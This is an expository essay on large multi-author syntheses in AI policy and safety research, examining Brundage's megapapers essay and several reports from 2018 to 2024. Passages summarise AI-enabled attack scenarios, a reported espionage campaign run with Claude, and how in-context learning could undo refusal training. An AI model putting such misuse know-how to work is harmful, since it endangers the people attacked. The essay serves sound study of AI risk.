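# The value and rarity of large collaborative syntheses in AI policy and safety research

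## What a large collaborative synthesis is and how one gets written

A large collaborative synthesis is a paper or report in which many authors from several disciplines, institutions and sectors (academia, industry, civil society and government) combine what they know about a subject into one connected argument. The largest examples are the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. Researchers in AI policy (how governments and companies should manage artificial intelligence) and AI safety (how to keep AI systems from causing harm) have written much smaller ones, usually with dozens of authors. Advocates of such syntheses consider them valuable and predictably rare, largely because academic careers reward other things.

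In *Megapapers and How to Write Them*, Miles Brundage argues that large collaborative syntheses in AI policy and safety research are both valuable and rare. He calls them "megapapers", alluding to megaprojects, the very large construction and engineering ventures that have their own research literature. Brundage formerly led the policy research and AGI readiness teams at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, according to *Miles Brundage*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people. Brundage now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits of AI companies. Kahn (2026) reported its founding in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, published in *Fortune* on 15 January 2026.

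Brundage wrote the essay between August 2025 and January 2026. In it he reproduces part of a document that OpenAI released with GPT-5 in August 2025, and he describes *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) as unfinished. He says he wrote the essay to put off work on that paper.

This account rests on Brundage's own experience. He does not count papers or measure their effects. For evidence of influence, he relies on people telling him that a paper helped someone early in their career make sense of a hard topic, or that it circulated inside a government agency he had wanted to reach. He admits to being "a bit biased" because he has spent thousands of hours on such work. He also names no project that collapsed, so his account does not show how often such attempts fail. It is good evidence of how people assemble a megapaper, but weak evidence of what megapapers achieve.

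### The definition and its edges

Brundage sets approximate thresholds of 20 or more authors, 15 or more institutions and 10 or more disciplines, with people from at least two of the four sectors. He treats size as a spectrum and puts the IPCC, with its thousands of scientists, at the far end.

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), a paper he advised on, shows how the thresholds work in practice. It proposes a digital credential that would let people prove to a website that they are human without revealing who they are. Its 32 authors list 25 affiliations, one of which is "Independent Researcher". Counting Harvard and Berkeley once each leaves 22 institutions. These include companies, universities and nonprofits, so the paper also meets the sector threshold. Disciplines are harder to count because a title page gives only names and employers. Anyone counting them would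 have to look up each author and then decide, for instance, whether cryptography and computer security are one discipline or two. This is a problem because Brundage relies on the discipline threshold to distinguish a megapaper from an ordinary big paper.

Papers with many authors from one discipline are fairly common. Chris Olah, a machine-learning researcher, noted in *Collaboration & Credit Principles* (2019) that TensorFlow (Google's machine-learning software) and AlphaGo (the Go-playing program) both came from collaborations of more than 20 people. Those papers have enough authors to count as large collaborative syntheses, but they are too narrow. A literature survey by thirty specialists in one field would also be too narrow, however complete, because its authors already read one another's work.

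Brundage excludes edited volumes because he wants a single argument, and an editor can collect forty authors from a dozen fields and still end up with forty separate ones. He concedes that the line is sometimes fine. Wikipedia is a far larger undertaking than any megapaper, but its editors do not advance a thesis. He also excludes system cards, the documents in which an AI company describes a new model's abilities, its risks and the tests it has undergone. Many people from many disciplines contribute to a system card, but typically they all work for one company. Most of the thinking happens while staff build and test the model, and the card summarises it afterwards, whereas contributors to a synthesis do much of their thinking as they write.

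The definition therefore combines counts with a judgement. Counting excludes single-discipline papers and system cards, but judging whether a document is coherent requires reading it.

### What the benefits would look like if they were real

Brundage first considers knowledge that is normally split between industries and disciplines. He thinks interesting things sometimes happen when authors combine what is known in several silos, which are research communities whose members mostly work with and read one another. For example, cryptographers have worked on anonymous credentials since the 1980s, while AI researchers know how fast machine-made text, voices and video are becoming hard to tell from real ones. Adler and colleagues needed both kinds of knowledge for the credentials paper, because their proposal relies on AI systems being unable to turn up in person or break well-made cryptography.

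One example does not show that the problem is general. If research communities are siloed, their members should rarely write together or cite each other, and researchers can count how often they do. If contact is already frequent, a synthesis would have little left to connect. The case for a synthesis would also be weaker if the silos existed but only one community used the finished paper.

A large synthesis can also be a costly signal, which is evidence of a belief that is credible because it took great effort to produce. When forty busy experts put months into a subject, outsiders can infer that they think it matters, and Brundage expects this signal to "crowd in" further work. If he is right, new authors and funders should enter a subject faster after its synthesis appears than they enter comparable subjects that had only ordinary papers. If the growth had already begun before publication,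 that would suggest the synthesis followed a trend rather than started it.

Readers can also learn less from a long author list when signing requires little work or agreement. The signal depends on the hours people put in, but readers see only their names. Brundage would admit as an author anyone who gave substantive feedback on the text, which might take an afternoon, and many of these papers say on the first page that authors need not endorse every claim.

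Brundage also holds that some topics are too complex for a smaller group to cover. This is the hardest of his claimed benefits to test, because nobody writes the same paper with both a small team and a large one. Indirect evidence would support him if specialists found serious errors in a small team's treatment of a sprawling subject, and would count against him if a small team got the same subject right by interviewing experts. Adler and colleagues, who number 32, thank about seventy other people for feedback and conversations. Three authors could in principle have consulted all hundred, so the dispute is about whether experts contribute more, or more carefully, as authors than as consultants.

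Finally, a synthesis is supposed to give newcomers a trustworthy "one-stop shop" where they can learn most of what a field knows and then push beyond it. It would be a good sign if teachers put the paper on reading lists and first-time authors in the field cited it years later, and a bad sign if it dated quickly or specialists found their own area badly described. Brundage grants that AI tools already do some of this synthesising, but he doubts that they can give a subject legitimacy.

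A synthesis helps newcomers most when there is a body of knowledge to summarise, but it is most useful as a signal when hardly anyone works on the subject yet. A single paper will therefore probably do one of these jobs much better than the other.

### Why there would be few of them

Brundage claims that large collaborative syntheses are rare and also that they are too rare. Work that takes thousands of hours would be uncommon even in a profession that rewarded it perfectly, so a low count alone would not show that anything is wrong. Someone would also have to show that the reasons for the low count are bad.

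Brundage gives four reasons. One is that academics place little value on the skills the work requires, chiefly managing large projects and working across disciplines. If he is right, we would expect academic hiring and promotion criteria to largely ignore those skills, and the people who lead syntheses to tend to work outside universities. The credentials paper has three corresponding authors, who answer for it after publication. All three gave a company as an affiliation, two OpenAI and one Microsoft, although one also had a Harvard post. This fits his explanation, but it fits equally well with the simpler one that large technology companies can afford to lend staff. Evidence that universities promote people on the strength of such papers would count against Brundage's account.

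Authors share the credit for a paper, meaning the recognition it brings them in hiring, promotion and funding, so each author's gain should shrink as the number of coauthors grows. But if a forty-author paper attracted so many readers that even its least prominent author gained more than from a small paper, the obstacle would mostly be people's belief that they would get little credit, though that belief might be enough to put them off.

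The subject can also be an obstacle, because before the paper comes out other researchers may not recognise it as a distinct topic, or may think it too unwieldy for anyone to summarise. If so, most syntheses should deal with subjects that already have a name and a following, and authors writing on unnamed subjects should report trouble finding collaborators and money. Several syntheses that launched new subjects without such trouble would be evidence against this explanation.

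Finally, any broad paper requires choices about framing, structure and scope. While writing the credentials paper, the coauthors disagreed over whether to base a credential on government identity documents, on people vouching for one another or on biometrics such as fingerprints, and over whether a system should be open to the whole world or to one region. The paper therefore argues for the value of such credentials in general and endorses no particular design. Large groups can avoid such disputes by narrowing the thesis to what everyone can sign, but readers then learn less about the disputed questions. The best evidence that framing is a serious obstacle would be abandoned projects, which leave few traces.

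### From a core group to a launch

Work starts with a core group of a few authors who decide the structure and thesis and edit the whole text. They may begin with a workshop, and may or may not tell the participants that the goal is a paper. Early on, they need to agree on what would count as success. Brundage's aims have included making an area of study or a type of policy respectable, raising awareness of a risk, writing down what a community already believes, and drawing in people from other disciplines.

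Once drafting has begun, the core group recruits authors with the expertise it lacks. Some join because a publication would help their careers, and others because they want to influence the conclusions, lend their reputation to a neglected subject or work with a particular person. Brundage advises timing each invitation to suit the person, since some people wait until the project is clearly making progress and others will join only if they can shape its foundations. Contributors also differ in ability. Some can take a section from outline to finished text, while others produce many ideas but cannot choose among them.

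As the draft grows, each section and each concern that runs across sections needs a named owner. The core group meets regularly to decide on framing, new authors, editing and the launch plan. It also has to get approval from authors' employers for any policy recommendations, which can matter a good deal when those employers are companies or governments. A project manager manages the work day to day and makes the smaller decisions alone. Brundage recommends being ready to redistribute the work drastically when owners get busy or fall behind. He advises junior contributors to take on neglected jobs such as references or copy-editing, do them visibly, and say at each step whether they expect authorship in return.

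The core group decides larger questions after hearing from the authors most affected. Brundage calls this style "consultative," a term he takes from Barry Bozeman and Jan Youtie, whose book *The Strength in Numbers* examines team research in science and engineering. Research teams can do groundbreaking work or end with colleagues who never work together again, according to the ASU News article *ASU professor's book explores why some research collaborations fail while others succeed*.

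Throughout the writing, one or two core authors should regularly edit the whole text. Near the end, the group brings in copy editors and designers and seeks comments from a wide range of readers. Adler and colleagues held feedback sessions with a committee of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, and at a Harvard research centre. They also had help from a copy editor and a typesetter. One or two people must also take responsibility for getting the paper finished, which Brundage calls exhausting.

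The launch involves at least one blog post, preferably several that the authors coordinate, and perhaps a dedicated website. Afterwards someone has to look after the community that has formed around the paper. The stages overlap, because authors should think about publicity early and a late discussion may still force a change of framing.

Brundage remarks that many of the same names recur across megapapers, and takes this as a sign that the work creates close communities. Steven Adler and Sean McGregor, for example, co-wrote both the credentials paper and the auditing paper. The overlap could also mean that a small circle is writing most of the syntheses and might be forming a silo of its own.

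### Preprints, peer review and the order of names

Authors often publish a synthesis as a preprint, a paper posted publicly before peer review or without it. In peer review, the editors of a journal or conference send a manuscript to a few researchers, who judge whether its claims hold up and recommend acceptance, revision or rejection. Authors can post a preprint without waiting for that verdict and revise it as often as they like. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, lists the auditing paper by Brundage (2026) and his coauthors as a preprint in its repository, and the version dated 27 January was already the third. No single reviewer can judge every claim in a paper that spans ten disciplines, so Brundage prefers to have different people informally check different sections.

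The order of names on a paper roughly indicates who did what. In many sciences, the first author did most of the work and the last led the laboratory. *At the credit crossroads*, an article in The Transmitter on authorship in neuroscience, describes this convention as still the default, though it suits large interdisciplinary projects poorly. Adler and colleagues explain in a note that they listed their three corresponding authors first, then 12 more "primary" authors in alphabetical order, then the remaining 17, also alphabetically.

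Olah, whose advice on authorship Brundage largely endorses, recommends writing down what each person contributed. He suggests that the group agree on this statement before discussing author order, because people find it easier to describe work than to rank it. If several people led the work, they can share first authorship or draw lots. Until the order is settled, drafts should carry the note "author order not finalized".

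### Two ways to fail

With too little central control, each owner writes a good section, but nobody makes the sections fit together. The result is effectively an edited volume. Readers can tell because terms change meaning between sections, points are repeated, and there is no thesis that can be stated in a sentence or two. To prevent this, Brundage recommends that the same one or two people repeatedly edit the whole text.

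Too much control produces a paper that a few people wrote and many signed. Brundage does not call this a megapaper, however long the author list. It may well read better than a real megapaper, since a few authors can be consistent more easily, but it doesn't connect the silos, and its author list is a false signal of broad collaboration. Readers have almost no way to detect this from the text. A contribution statement helps if it is honest and specific. In the credentials paper, an asterisk marks the 15 of 32 authors who "contributed most significantly to the direction and content". By the authors' own account, the work had a broad base, although the asterisks don't show which parts any of the 15 wrote.

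## The 2018 malicious-use report and the 2021 foundation-models report

If large syntheses work as costly signals, they should draw new people and money into a subject. Two reports are good tests of this because their authors tried to define subjects that others had treated only in pieces. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) covers how criminals, terrorists and repressive governments might use AI. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021) describes large, adaptable models such as GPT-3 and names them "foundation models", a term that researchers and lawmakers soon adopted.

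### When a long author list is informative

Economists who study signalling argue that an action reveals a belief only if people without that belief would not have taken it. Suppose an expert gains a private benefit *b* from being an author, such as a publication or useful contacts. She places a value *c* on the time the work takes and a value *v* on getting the subject noticed. She joins if *b* + *v* is greater than *c*. When *c* is greater than *b*, *v* has to make up the difference, so only someone who cares about the subject will sign. When *b* is greater than *c*, as it may be for someone who only comments on a draft, she would join for the private benefit alone, so her authorship isn't evidence that she cares about the subject.

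A long author list is also weaker evidence that a subject is important if the authors did not decide separately to work on it. Forty people at forty employers who each judged the subject worth their time are stronger evidence than forty colleagues whose university is launching a centre on it. The list makes no difference to outsiders who already think the subject important.

### A workshop in Oxford

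The 2018 report grew out of a workshop called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Brundage, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, chaired it with Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They held it under Chatham House rules, which let participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. The participant list has 36 names. On the first day, specialists gave talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, and participants broke into groups to discuss possible attacks and then possible defences. A smaller group met on the second day, agreed that the subject needed a research agenda, and voted on which countermeasures looked useful and feasible.

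Brundage, Avin and others then wrote a draft and sent it to everyone who had attended and to other experts. The Cambridge centre lists the report as a "peer-reviewed paper", but the only review described in its appendix is this circulation of the draft.

Of the 26 authors on the title page, 16 had been at the workshop and 10 joined later. Those who joined later included Bobby Filar and Hyrum Anderson of the security company Endgame, whose experiments with AI that helps malware escape detection went into the text, and Gregory Allen, who had recently co-written a report on AI and US national security that covered some of the same topics. Counting each university once, the authors came from 14 institutions, one short of Brundage's rough threshold. These were universities, companies and nonprofits, but no government bodies.

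Attendance at the workshop may be better evidence of commitment than the author list. Twenty of the 36 participants never became authors, so the prospect of a publication is a poor explanation for why they came, though a day or two with leading researchers is also a good way to make contacts. Their presence shows that they found the question interesting, but not that they accepted the answers. Brundage and colleagues say in a margin note that not all participants necessarily agreed with the report.

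### How the report joined three kinds of knowledge

By 2018, a congressional hearing, a White House workshop and a Department of Homeland Security report had touched on the malicious use of AI, and researchers had analysed particular cases, such as the subversion of autonomous weapons. But Brundage and colleagues said that nobody had yet examined AI and malicious intent as a whole.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* began with properties that many AI systems share. A trained system can often do a task more cheaply than a person, and anyone with enough computing power can run many copies. It may also do the task better than any person could. An attacker who uses it can stay anonymous and far from the victim. New methods spread quickly because researchers publish their papers and code. The systems also have weaknesses, such as images that look normal to people but cause a program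 to misread a stop sign. The report concluded from these properties that familiar attacks would become cheaper and more common, that new ones would appear, and that attacks in general would become more effective, better targeted and harder to trace.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" sorts the threats into three domains, which it describes as overlapping. Digital security concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems. Physical security concerns harm to people and infrastructure, for instance by drones. Political security concerns a society's ability to hold truthful public debates and act on them, which fake videos or automated surveillance could damage.

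One of their scenarios crosses at least one of these boundaries. Jackie manages a security robot that recognises employees' faces and sounds an alarm at strangers. The manufacturer guarantees that nobody can hack its core software. An AI system uses Jackie's online profile and other public information to infer that she likes model trains, then produces an advertisement for a train-set sale near her house. A freelancer builds a malicious brochure for the sale, which Jackie requests by email and opens. When she logs back into the robot's control console, the malware sends her password to a server, where criminals will soon buy it.

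A machine-learning researcher could have supplied the first part of the story. Researchers at the security company ZeroFox had already built a system that wrote tweets to match a user's interests and got many people to click on the links. A security specialist would know that attackers had always had to choose between mass emails, which fool few people, and tailored messages, which take skilled labour. Someone like Jackie was seldom worth that labour, but an automated system makes her a sensible target. The specialist would also see that uncrackable software is little help once an intruder has the administrator's password.

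Combining these two pieces of knowledge reveals the policy problem. If attackers can target everyone, their victims will include individuals, small firms and poor states that cannot pay for good defences. Brundage and colleagues therefore look to regulation, nonprofit suppliers of security tools and large technology companies, which already filter spam for millions of people. The stolen password also controls a machine that moves around a building, so a digital attack could become a physical one. In a separate scenario, a cleaning robot carries a bomb to a finance minister.

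Two or three well-chosen people could probably have written the Jackie scenario quickly. The group's breadth is more useful in the discussion of remedies, which draws on computer security, export controls and the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to suspend some experiments with recombinant DNA.

### What the authors recommended

The four main recommendations are broad. Brundage and colleagues asked policymakers to work closely with technical researchers, and AI researchers to take seriously the harm others could do with their work. Participants at the workshop had worried that officials with little technical knowledge would write bad rules, and that researchers would avoid the subject for fear of tarnishing their field. Brundage and colleagues also wanted AI researchers to adopt practices from fields with more experience of handling research that could be misused, and to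 bring more kinds of experts into the discussion.

The research agenda behind the recommendations was more specific. It included "red teaming", in which an organisation asks people to attack its own systems to find weaknesses before others do. It also included questions about openness, which were awkward for a field that published almost everything. One was whether researchers should assess the risks of some results before publishing them. Another was whether a company could let customers use a powerful system through a central service without giving them the technical details. The authors stressed the benefits of openness and endorsed no particular restriction. Even so, Brundage recalls that people found the report's narrative "pretty spicy and novel" at the time.

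### A footnote for the lawyers

Controversial claims are awkward for the authors' employers. A company's name on the title page can suggest that the company approves of the paper, and its lawyers may want to check every recommendation before an employee signs. When a dozen or more employers are involved, an objection from any one of them could delay the paper for months or weaken its conclusions.

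The 2018 report deals with this only briefly. Besides the margin note about workshop participants, it says near the end that many disagreements remain among the co-authors. Two years later, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which has 59 authors, proposed ways for AI developers to back up what they say about their systems. Its disclaimer is much more explicit and appears in a footnote on the first page. The footnote explains that every author contributed substantive ideas or work, which could mean reviewing a single section, and that for everyone except the five corresponding authors, "inclusion as author does not imply endorsement of all aspects of the report".

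This fits the wording that Brundage recommends in his essay, which he jokes "avoided a thousand conversations with Legal". Employees can contribute what they know, and their employers can plausibly deny having agreed with the paper if it causes controversy. Other large syntheses have since reused the language, including the 2026 paper on auditing AI companies.

Because of the footnote, a regulator who reads the 2020 recommendations on outside auditing of AI systems cannot tell which of the other 54 authors support them. In the terms used earlier, the footnote lowers *c*, since signing no longer risks a fight with one's employer or a public commitment to somebody else's opinion. More people therefore sign, but each signature is weaker evidence of agreement. Without the footnote, some people from industry and government might not have taken part, and the paper would have lost their knowledge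 as well as their names. Authors could recover some of this information by stating which sections each of them endorses.

### The forecasts eight years on

Brundage and colleagues limited themselves to technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, a period that ended in early 2023. They offered their scenarios as illustrations, without probabilities, so nobody can score them strictly. Later events are a fairer test of the scenarios' direction than of their timing.

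When the malicious-use report was published in 2018, its authors knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, although 62% of respondents in a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, expected one within a year. In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. Anthropic's account of its own product deserves some caution, but the episode closely resembles the automation of skilled labour that the 2018 report had described. Two of the report's authors, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, were at OpenAI in 2018 and later helped to found Anthropic.

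*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* was also right about forgery. It said there was no obvious reason why synthetic voices could not become indistinguishable from real ones, and in May 2025 the FBI warned that someone was impersonating senior American officials with AI-generated voice messages. The report's physical scenarios have held up less well. Armies have added autonomy to their drones, notably in Ukraine, but assassinations by service robots have not become a familiar threat.

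*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted that malicious uses of AI would increase as people used AI more. That was hard to get wrong, since it is true of almost any general technology. The report was more valuable for identifying how AI could make it easy to tailor attacks to people who previously weren't worth the effort.

The report's accuracy also makes its influence harder to prove. If attackers were about to take up AI, researchers and officials would have become interested in the subject when the attacks began, even without the report.

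### Stanford gives the models a name

The second report came out in August 2021, with more than 100 authors, all at Stanford. Because it comes from one institution in one sector, it is only partly a large collaborative synthesis. Its 26 topic sections do span many disciplines, from robotics and computer hardware to healthcare, law, economics and the philosophy of understanding.

Bommasani and colleagues define a foundation model as one that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. The training generally relies on self-supervision, in which the model learns from data that nobody has labeled by hand. For example, a program hides a word in a sentence, and the model learns to predict it. Adapting the trained model to a particular task takes far less data than training a new one.

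"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" is organized around two ideas, emergence and homogenization. Emergence refers to abilities that nobody explicitly built. GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) against 1.5 billion for its predecessor GPT-2, could attempt a new task from a written description alone, though nobody had trained it specifically to do that. Homogenization is the growing reliance of many different systems on a few models. Improvements and defects in those models both carry over to everything built on them. A bias in one model could turn up in a hospital, a court and a school, which gives doctors, lawyers and teachers a reason to read about the same technology. This shared problem makes the report more than a collection of essays, although it has so many sections that it is close to being an edited volume rather than a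 synthesis.

Bommasani and colleagues thought a new term was necessary. "Pretrained model" and "self-supervised model" described the technique but did not convey its importance to people outside machine learning. "Language model" was too narrow, since similar methods already worked on images and protein sequences. "General-purpose model" left out that such a model is unfinished and needs adapting. They chose "foundation" because a foundation is also incomplete by itself, other people build on it, and the consequences are serious if it is bad. They added that they did not yet know whether these foundations were trustworthy.

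### Objections to the name and the paradigm

Many critics considered the 2021 report boastful. It described AI as undergoing a "paradigm shift", and the invitation to the *Workshop on Foundation Models* called this "a sweeping paradigm shift in AI". The Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), the new Stanford centre behind the report, held the workshop on 23 and 24 August 2021. There Jitendra Malik, a computer-vision researcher at Berkeley, objected that the models had no real foundation, because their command of language was not grounded in perception or action. Soon afterwards Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, both of New York University, published a critique arguing that Stanford had given a grand new name to an existing approach, and that models which fail unpredictably are a poor base for further work.

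The Stanford group replied that they had deliberately written "foundation" and not "foundational". They meant a base that others could build on, and were not claiming that the models embodied the basic principles of intelligence. The distinction was easy to miss, and VentureBeat, a technology news site, wrote about "foundational" models on the day the report came out.

The reply answers criticism of the name better than criticism of the paradigm. Bommasani and colleagues concede in the report that the underlying technology was not new, and the shift they describe is partly a change in how researchers worked. Before 2019, self-supervised training of language models was one specialism within language research. After Google's BERT model appeared, most researchers in the field started from an existing model of this kind. This was a fair description of practice in 2021, but Malik, Marcus and Davis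 were mainly disputing whether the approach could ever produce understanding, and its wide adoption does not show that it could. Since 2021 the models have improved so much that it is hard to argue that nobody can build anything substantial on them, but the complaint about unpredictable failures has held up better.

The report was a weaker signal than its author list suggests. The authors shared an employer, and their university was opening a centre on the subject. VentureBeat put the centre's team at roughly 160 students, faculty members and researchers. Many of the authors stood to gain if the subject became prominent, so *b*, as used earlier, was large. Machine-learning researchers had used BERT for more than two years, so they also had little to learn from being told that such models were important. Lawyers and economists may have had more to learn, and the range of disciplines could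 well have mattered more to them than the number of authors.

### What would have happened anyway

Neither report can be compared with an obvious similar subject that had no synthesis. Comparing interest before and after publication would mislead, because progress in AI probably caused both the reports and the later interest. In late 2017, for example, while Brundage and his co-authors were writing, Reddit users began posting "deepfakes", videos in which software had swapped one person's face for another's. The report included the episode, which would have alarmed people even if the report had never been published.

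Citation counts also would not settle whether the report influenced later research. A researcher who already planned to study automated phishing might cite it in her opening paragraph because it is broad and has a clear title. Stronger evidence would be people with no ties to the original authors who changed their plans after reading the report, or later work that adopted an idea that first appeared in it.

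Brundage believes that the 2018 report succeeded in "sparking more interest in and work on the topic", but he offers no data. Some of that interest seems to predate the report. Government bodies had already discussed the threat, and at least one funder was already interested, since the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, helped pay for the report.

The 2020 report is the clearest later sign of the 2018 report's influence. Ten of the 26 authors from 2018 signed it, along with three other people who had attended the Oxford workshop and 46 who had done neither. Some of its recommendations, including red teaming and more secure hardware for AI, develop items from the 2018 research agenda. This shows a community growing around the earlier work, as Brundage says such communities do. It is weaker evidence that strangers read the 2018 report and decided to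 work on misuse, because the same core group was recruiting, with Brundage, Avin and Haydn Belfield among the corresponding authors, and the newcomers joined a project on a related subject.

Some of the report's influence may have come through its authors' jobs. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Clark, Amodei and Brundage all then worked, held back the full version of GPT-2 because of concern about malicious uses, a decision in keeping with the report's questions about openness. Writing the report may have persuaded colleagues or given them a vocabulary for the decision. It is equally possible that the three would have urged caution anyway.

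The Stanford report, the research centre and the workshop later that month were parts of one initiative, so the centre should not be counted as a consequence of the report. When Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, introduced the centre, it wrote that the centre's members had already produced the report. The spread of the models cannot be a consequence of the report either. The report dates the start of that spread to around the end of 2018, and Google was using BERT in its search engine before the report appeared.

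The term "foundation model" is much easier to trace than interest in a subject, because the report coined it. Researchers took it up quickly. According to Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, the Princeton researcher Sayash Kapoor led a section on open foundation models in an international safety report and co-wrote an article on them in *Science*. Kapoor also co-wrote a book about AI hype, so by then the term was evidently acceptable to people who did not want to promote the models. However, his co-authors on the *Science* article included Bommasani and Percy Liang, who directed the Stanford centre, so the term had spread partly through the people who introduced it.

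President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set reporting duties for developers of "dual-use foundation models". The phrase combines Stanford's term "foundation model" with an older term for technology that has both civilian and military uses. Without the report, the drafters would almost certainly have chosen another phrase, but it is much less clear that they would have written a different rule, since ChatGPT had already drawn governments' attention to the technology by 2023.

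The European Union's experience suggests they would not. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for providers of "foundation models" in its version of the AI Act. The final law, adopted in 2024, regulates "general-purpose AI models", almost the same term Bommasani and colleagues had rejected three years earlier.

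## The 2024 papers that list a field's open problems

The reports of 2018 and 2021 were meant to convince outsiders that a subject mattered. Outsiders who agree then need something to work on, and a student new to AI safety can easily spend months looking for a problem that is unsolved, useful and small enough to finish. Two large papers from 2024 list open problems. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) collects research questions about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) does the same for the technical tools that governments and others would need to oversee AI. Brundage names both as examples of megapapers, so they are a good test of his claim that a synthesis can give newcomers one place to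 start.

They promise less than he does, though. Anwar and colleagues say that they "do not attempt a comprehensive survey of any area", and Reuel and colleagues call their list incomplete. Both papers mainly describe what isn't yet known, with enough background to explain why the gaps matter.

### Authors and reviewers

| | Anwar and colleagues | Reuel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 42 | 33 |
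| Listed affiliations | 23 | 25 |
| Preprint | April 2024 | July 2024 |
| Journal version | September 2024 | April 2025 |

Usman Anwar, then at Cambridge, led the language-model paper, whose main text is about 100 pages long. Its title page shows more than most about who did what. Symbols mark 14 of his coauthors as major contributors and 16 as advisers, and the other 11 have no mark. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists alive, is marked as an adviser, so readers drawn by his name can see that he did not write most of the paper.

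Anka Reuel and Ben Bucknall contributed equally to the governance paper and listed their names in random order. They are the only authors readers can assume endorse all of it, because the first page carries a version of the disclaimer that Brundage recommends. Five people, including Bengio, signed both papers, which fits Brundage's remark that the same names keep appearing.

Nearly all the affiliations in the language-model paper are universities, and none is a leading AI company. Anwar and colleagues present this as an advantage, because they think the agendas AI companies publish mostly cover the research directions each company already favours. The drawback is that most of the practical knowledge about developing these models responsibly is kept inside those companies, as they also say.

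Both papers appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal that posts its reviews publicly. Its editors ask reviewers whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested, but not to predict a paper's importance. Brundage thinks formal peer review is "probably a waste of time" for megapapers. These two cases show that a journal can review and publish such papers without delaying access to them, since both were available as preprints months earlier. In 2025, arXiv, the field's main preprint server, restricted that route for such papers. The two cases don't show that the reviewers caught many problems. As Brundage argued, a handful of people can't check 18 research areas closely.

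### From a gap in knowledge to a thesis topic

The language-model paper divides its subject into 18 challenges. Seven concern the scientific understanding of the models, six concern the methods for developing and deploying them, and five concern the "sociotechnical" problems that arise when people use them, such as deliberate misuse, lost jobs and weak regulation. Anwar and colleagues call a challenge foundational if it would be very hard to assure safety without overcoming it. Each challenge ends with numbered questions, 214 in all, each meant to be about the size of a graduate thesis.

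The definitions also help newcomers, because researchers use the same words differently. Anwar and colleagues call a system aligned when it is trying to behave as its developer intends, and safe when it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned harm. An aligned system can therefore still be unsafe, for example because it isn't competent enough to do what its developer wanted. Assurance is any way of providing evidence that a system is safe or aligned.

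The first challenge, for example, concerns in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from its prompt without any change to its parameters. Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but that training may fail if a user can teach the model new behaviour in a prompt.

Researchers had two explanations for this ability. The model might match the prompt to patterns it absorbed during training, or training might have produced a learning algorithm inside the model that runs on the examples in the prompt. The second possibility is known as mesa-optimization. Experiments had shown that transformers, the type of network behind these models, can approximate gradient descent (a standard way of reducing a model's errors step by step) on simple statistical problems, but it was unclear whether models trained on ordinary text do anything similar. Even for linear regression, which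 fits a straight line to data, researchers disagreed about which algorithm the transformer was running.

The section then explains why the dispute matters to safety researchers. Aleksandar Petrov, one of the coauthors, had shown with colleagues that a fairly small transformer can approximate any continuous function if given the right prompt. Some models might therefore be impossible to safeguard by further training. But their construction relies on hand-set parameters and unrealistically long prompts, so a student could ask whether ordinary training ever produces such a model. She would have reached that research question in about three pages, without knowing about the dispute beforehand.

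Anwar and colleagues expect readers with a first-year graduate student's knowledge of machine learning to be able to follow the technical sections. They also had in mind the many academics who felt, after the success of large language models, that useful research now required computing budgets only companies could afford. The list is partly a rebuttal to that view, since many of its questions depend more on ideas than on computing power.

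The questions are uneven, however. Governance is one of the 18 challenges but has 34 of the 214 questions. One is how to re-check a system efficiently after an upgrade, which could well make a thesis. Others are how the whole world could govern these models together and whether governments should try to moderate the pace of AI progress. A doctoral student could write about either of those but could not expect to settle it, and the list does little to distinguish such questions from ones she could answer.

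### A grid for governance problems

Reuel, Bucknall and their coauthors define technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. Bucknall explained the idea in a talk, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a week before he expected the preprint to appear. He said technical work can identify where intervention is needed, inform choices between policies whose success depends on technical details, and improve the options by supplying tools for enforcing rules. He added that this work is only one part of governance and serves the political and social parts.

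The paper sorts problems by what someone wants to govern (the target) and what they need to be able to do (the capacity). The four targets are data, computing power, models and deployed systems. Four of the six capacities (assessment, access, verification and security) are paired with each target, which gives 16 categories. For example, testing what a model can do falls under the assessment of models, and watermarking a chatbot's output so that people can later recognise it falls under the verification of deployed systems. The other two capacities, turning broad principles into working rules and monitoring the AI industry as a whole, apply across all the targets.

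The grid suits people who have a skill but haven't chosen a research subject. A cryptographer who knows how to prove a fact without revealing the data behind it can go to the verification boxes and see which facts regulators would like proved. Reuel and colleagues also include a table that matches sections to readers' backgrounds. Someone who starts with a policy has more work to do, because a single policy usually involves problems from several boxes. Suppose a law requires safety tests for any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Regulators would have to measure how much computing power a model used, check that the developer reported it honestly, and know which tests to demand.

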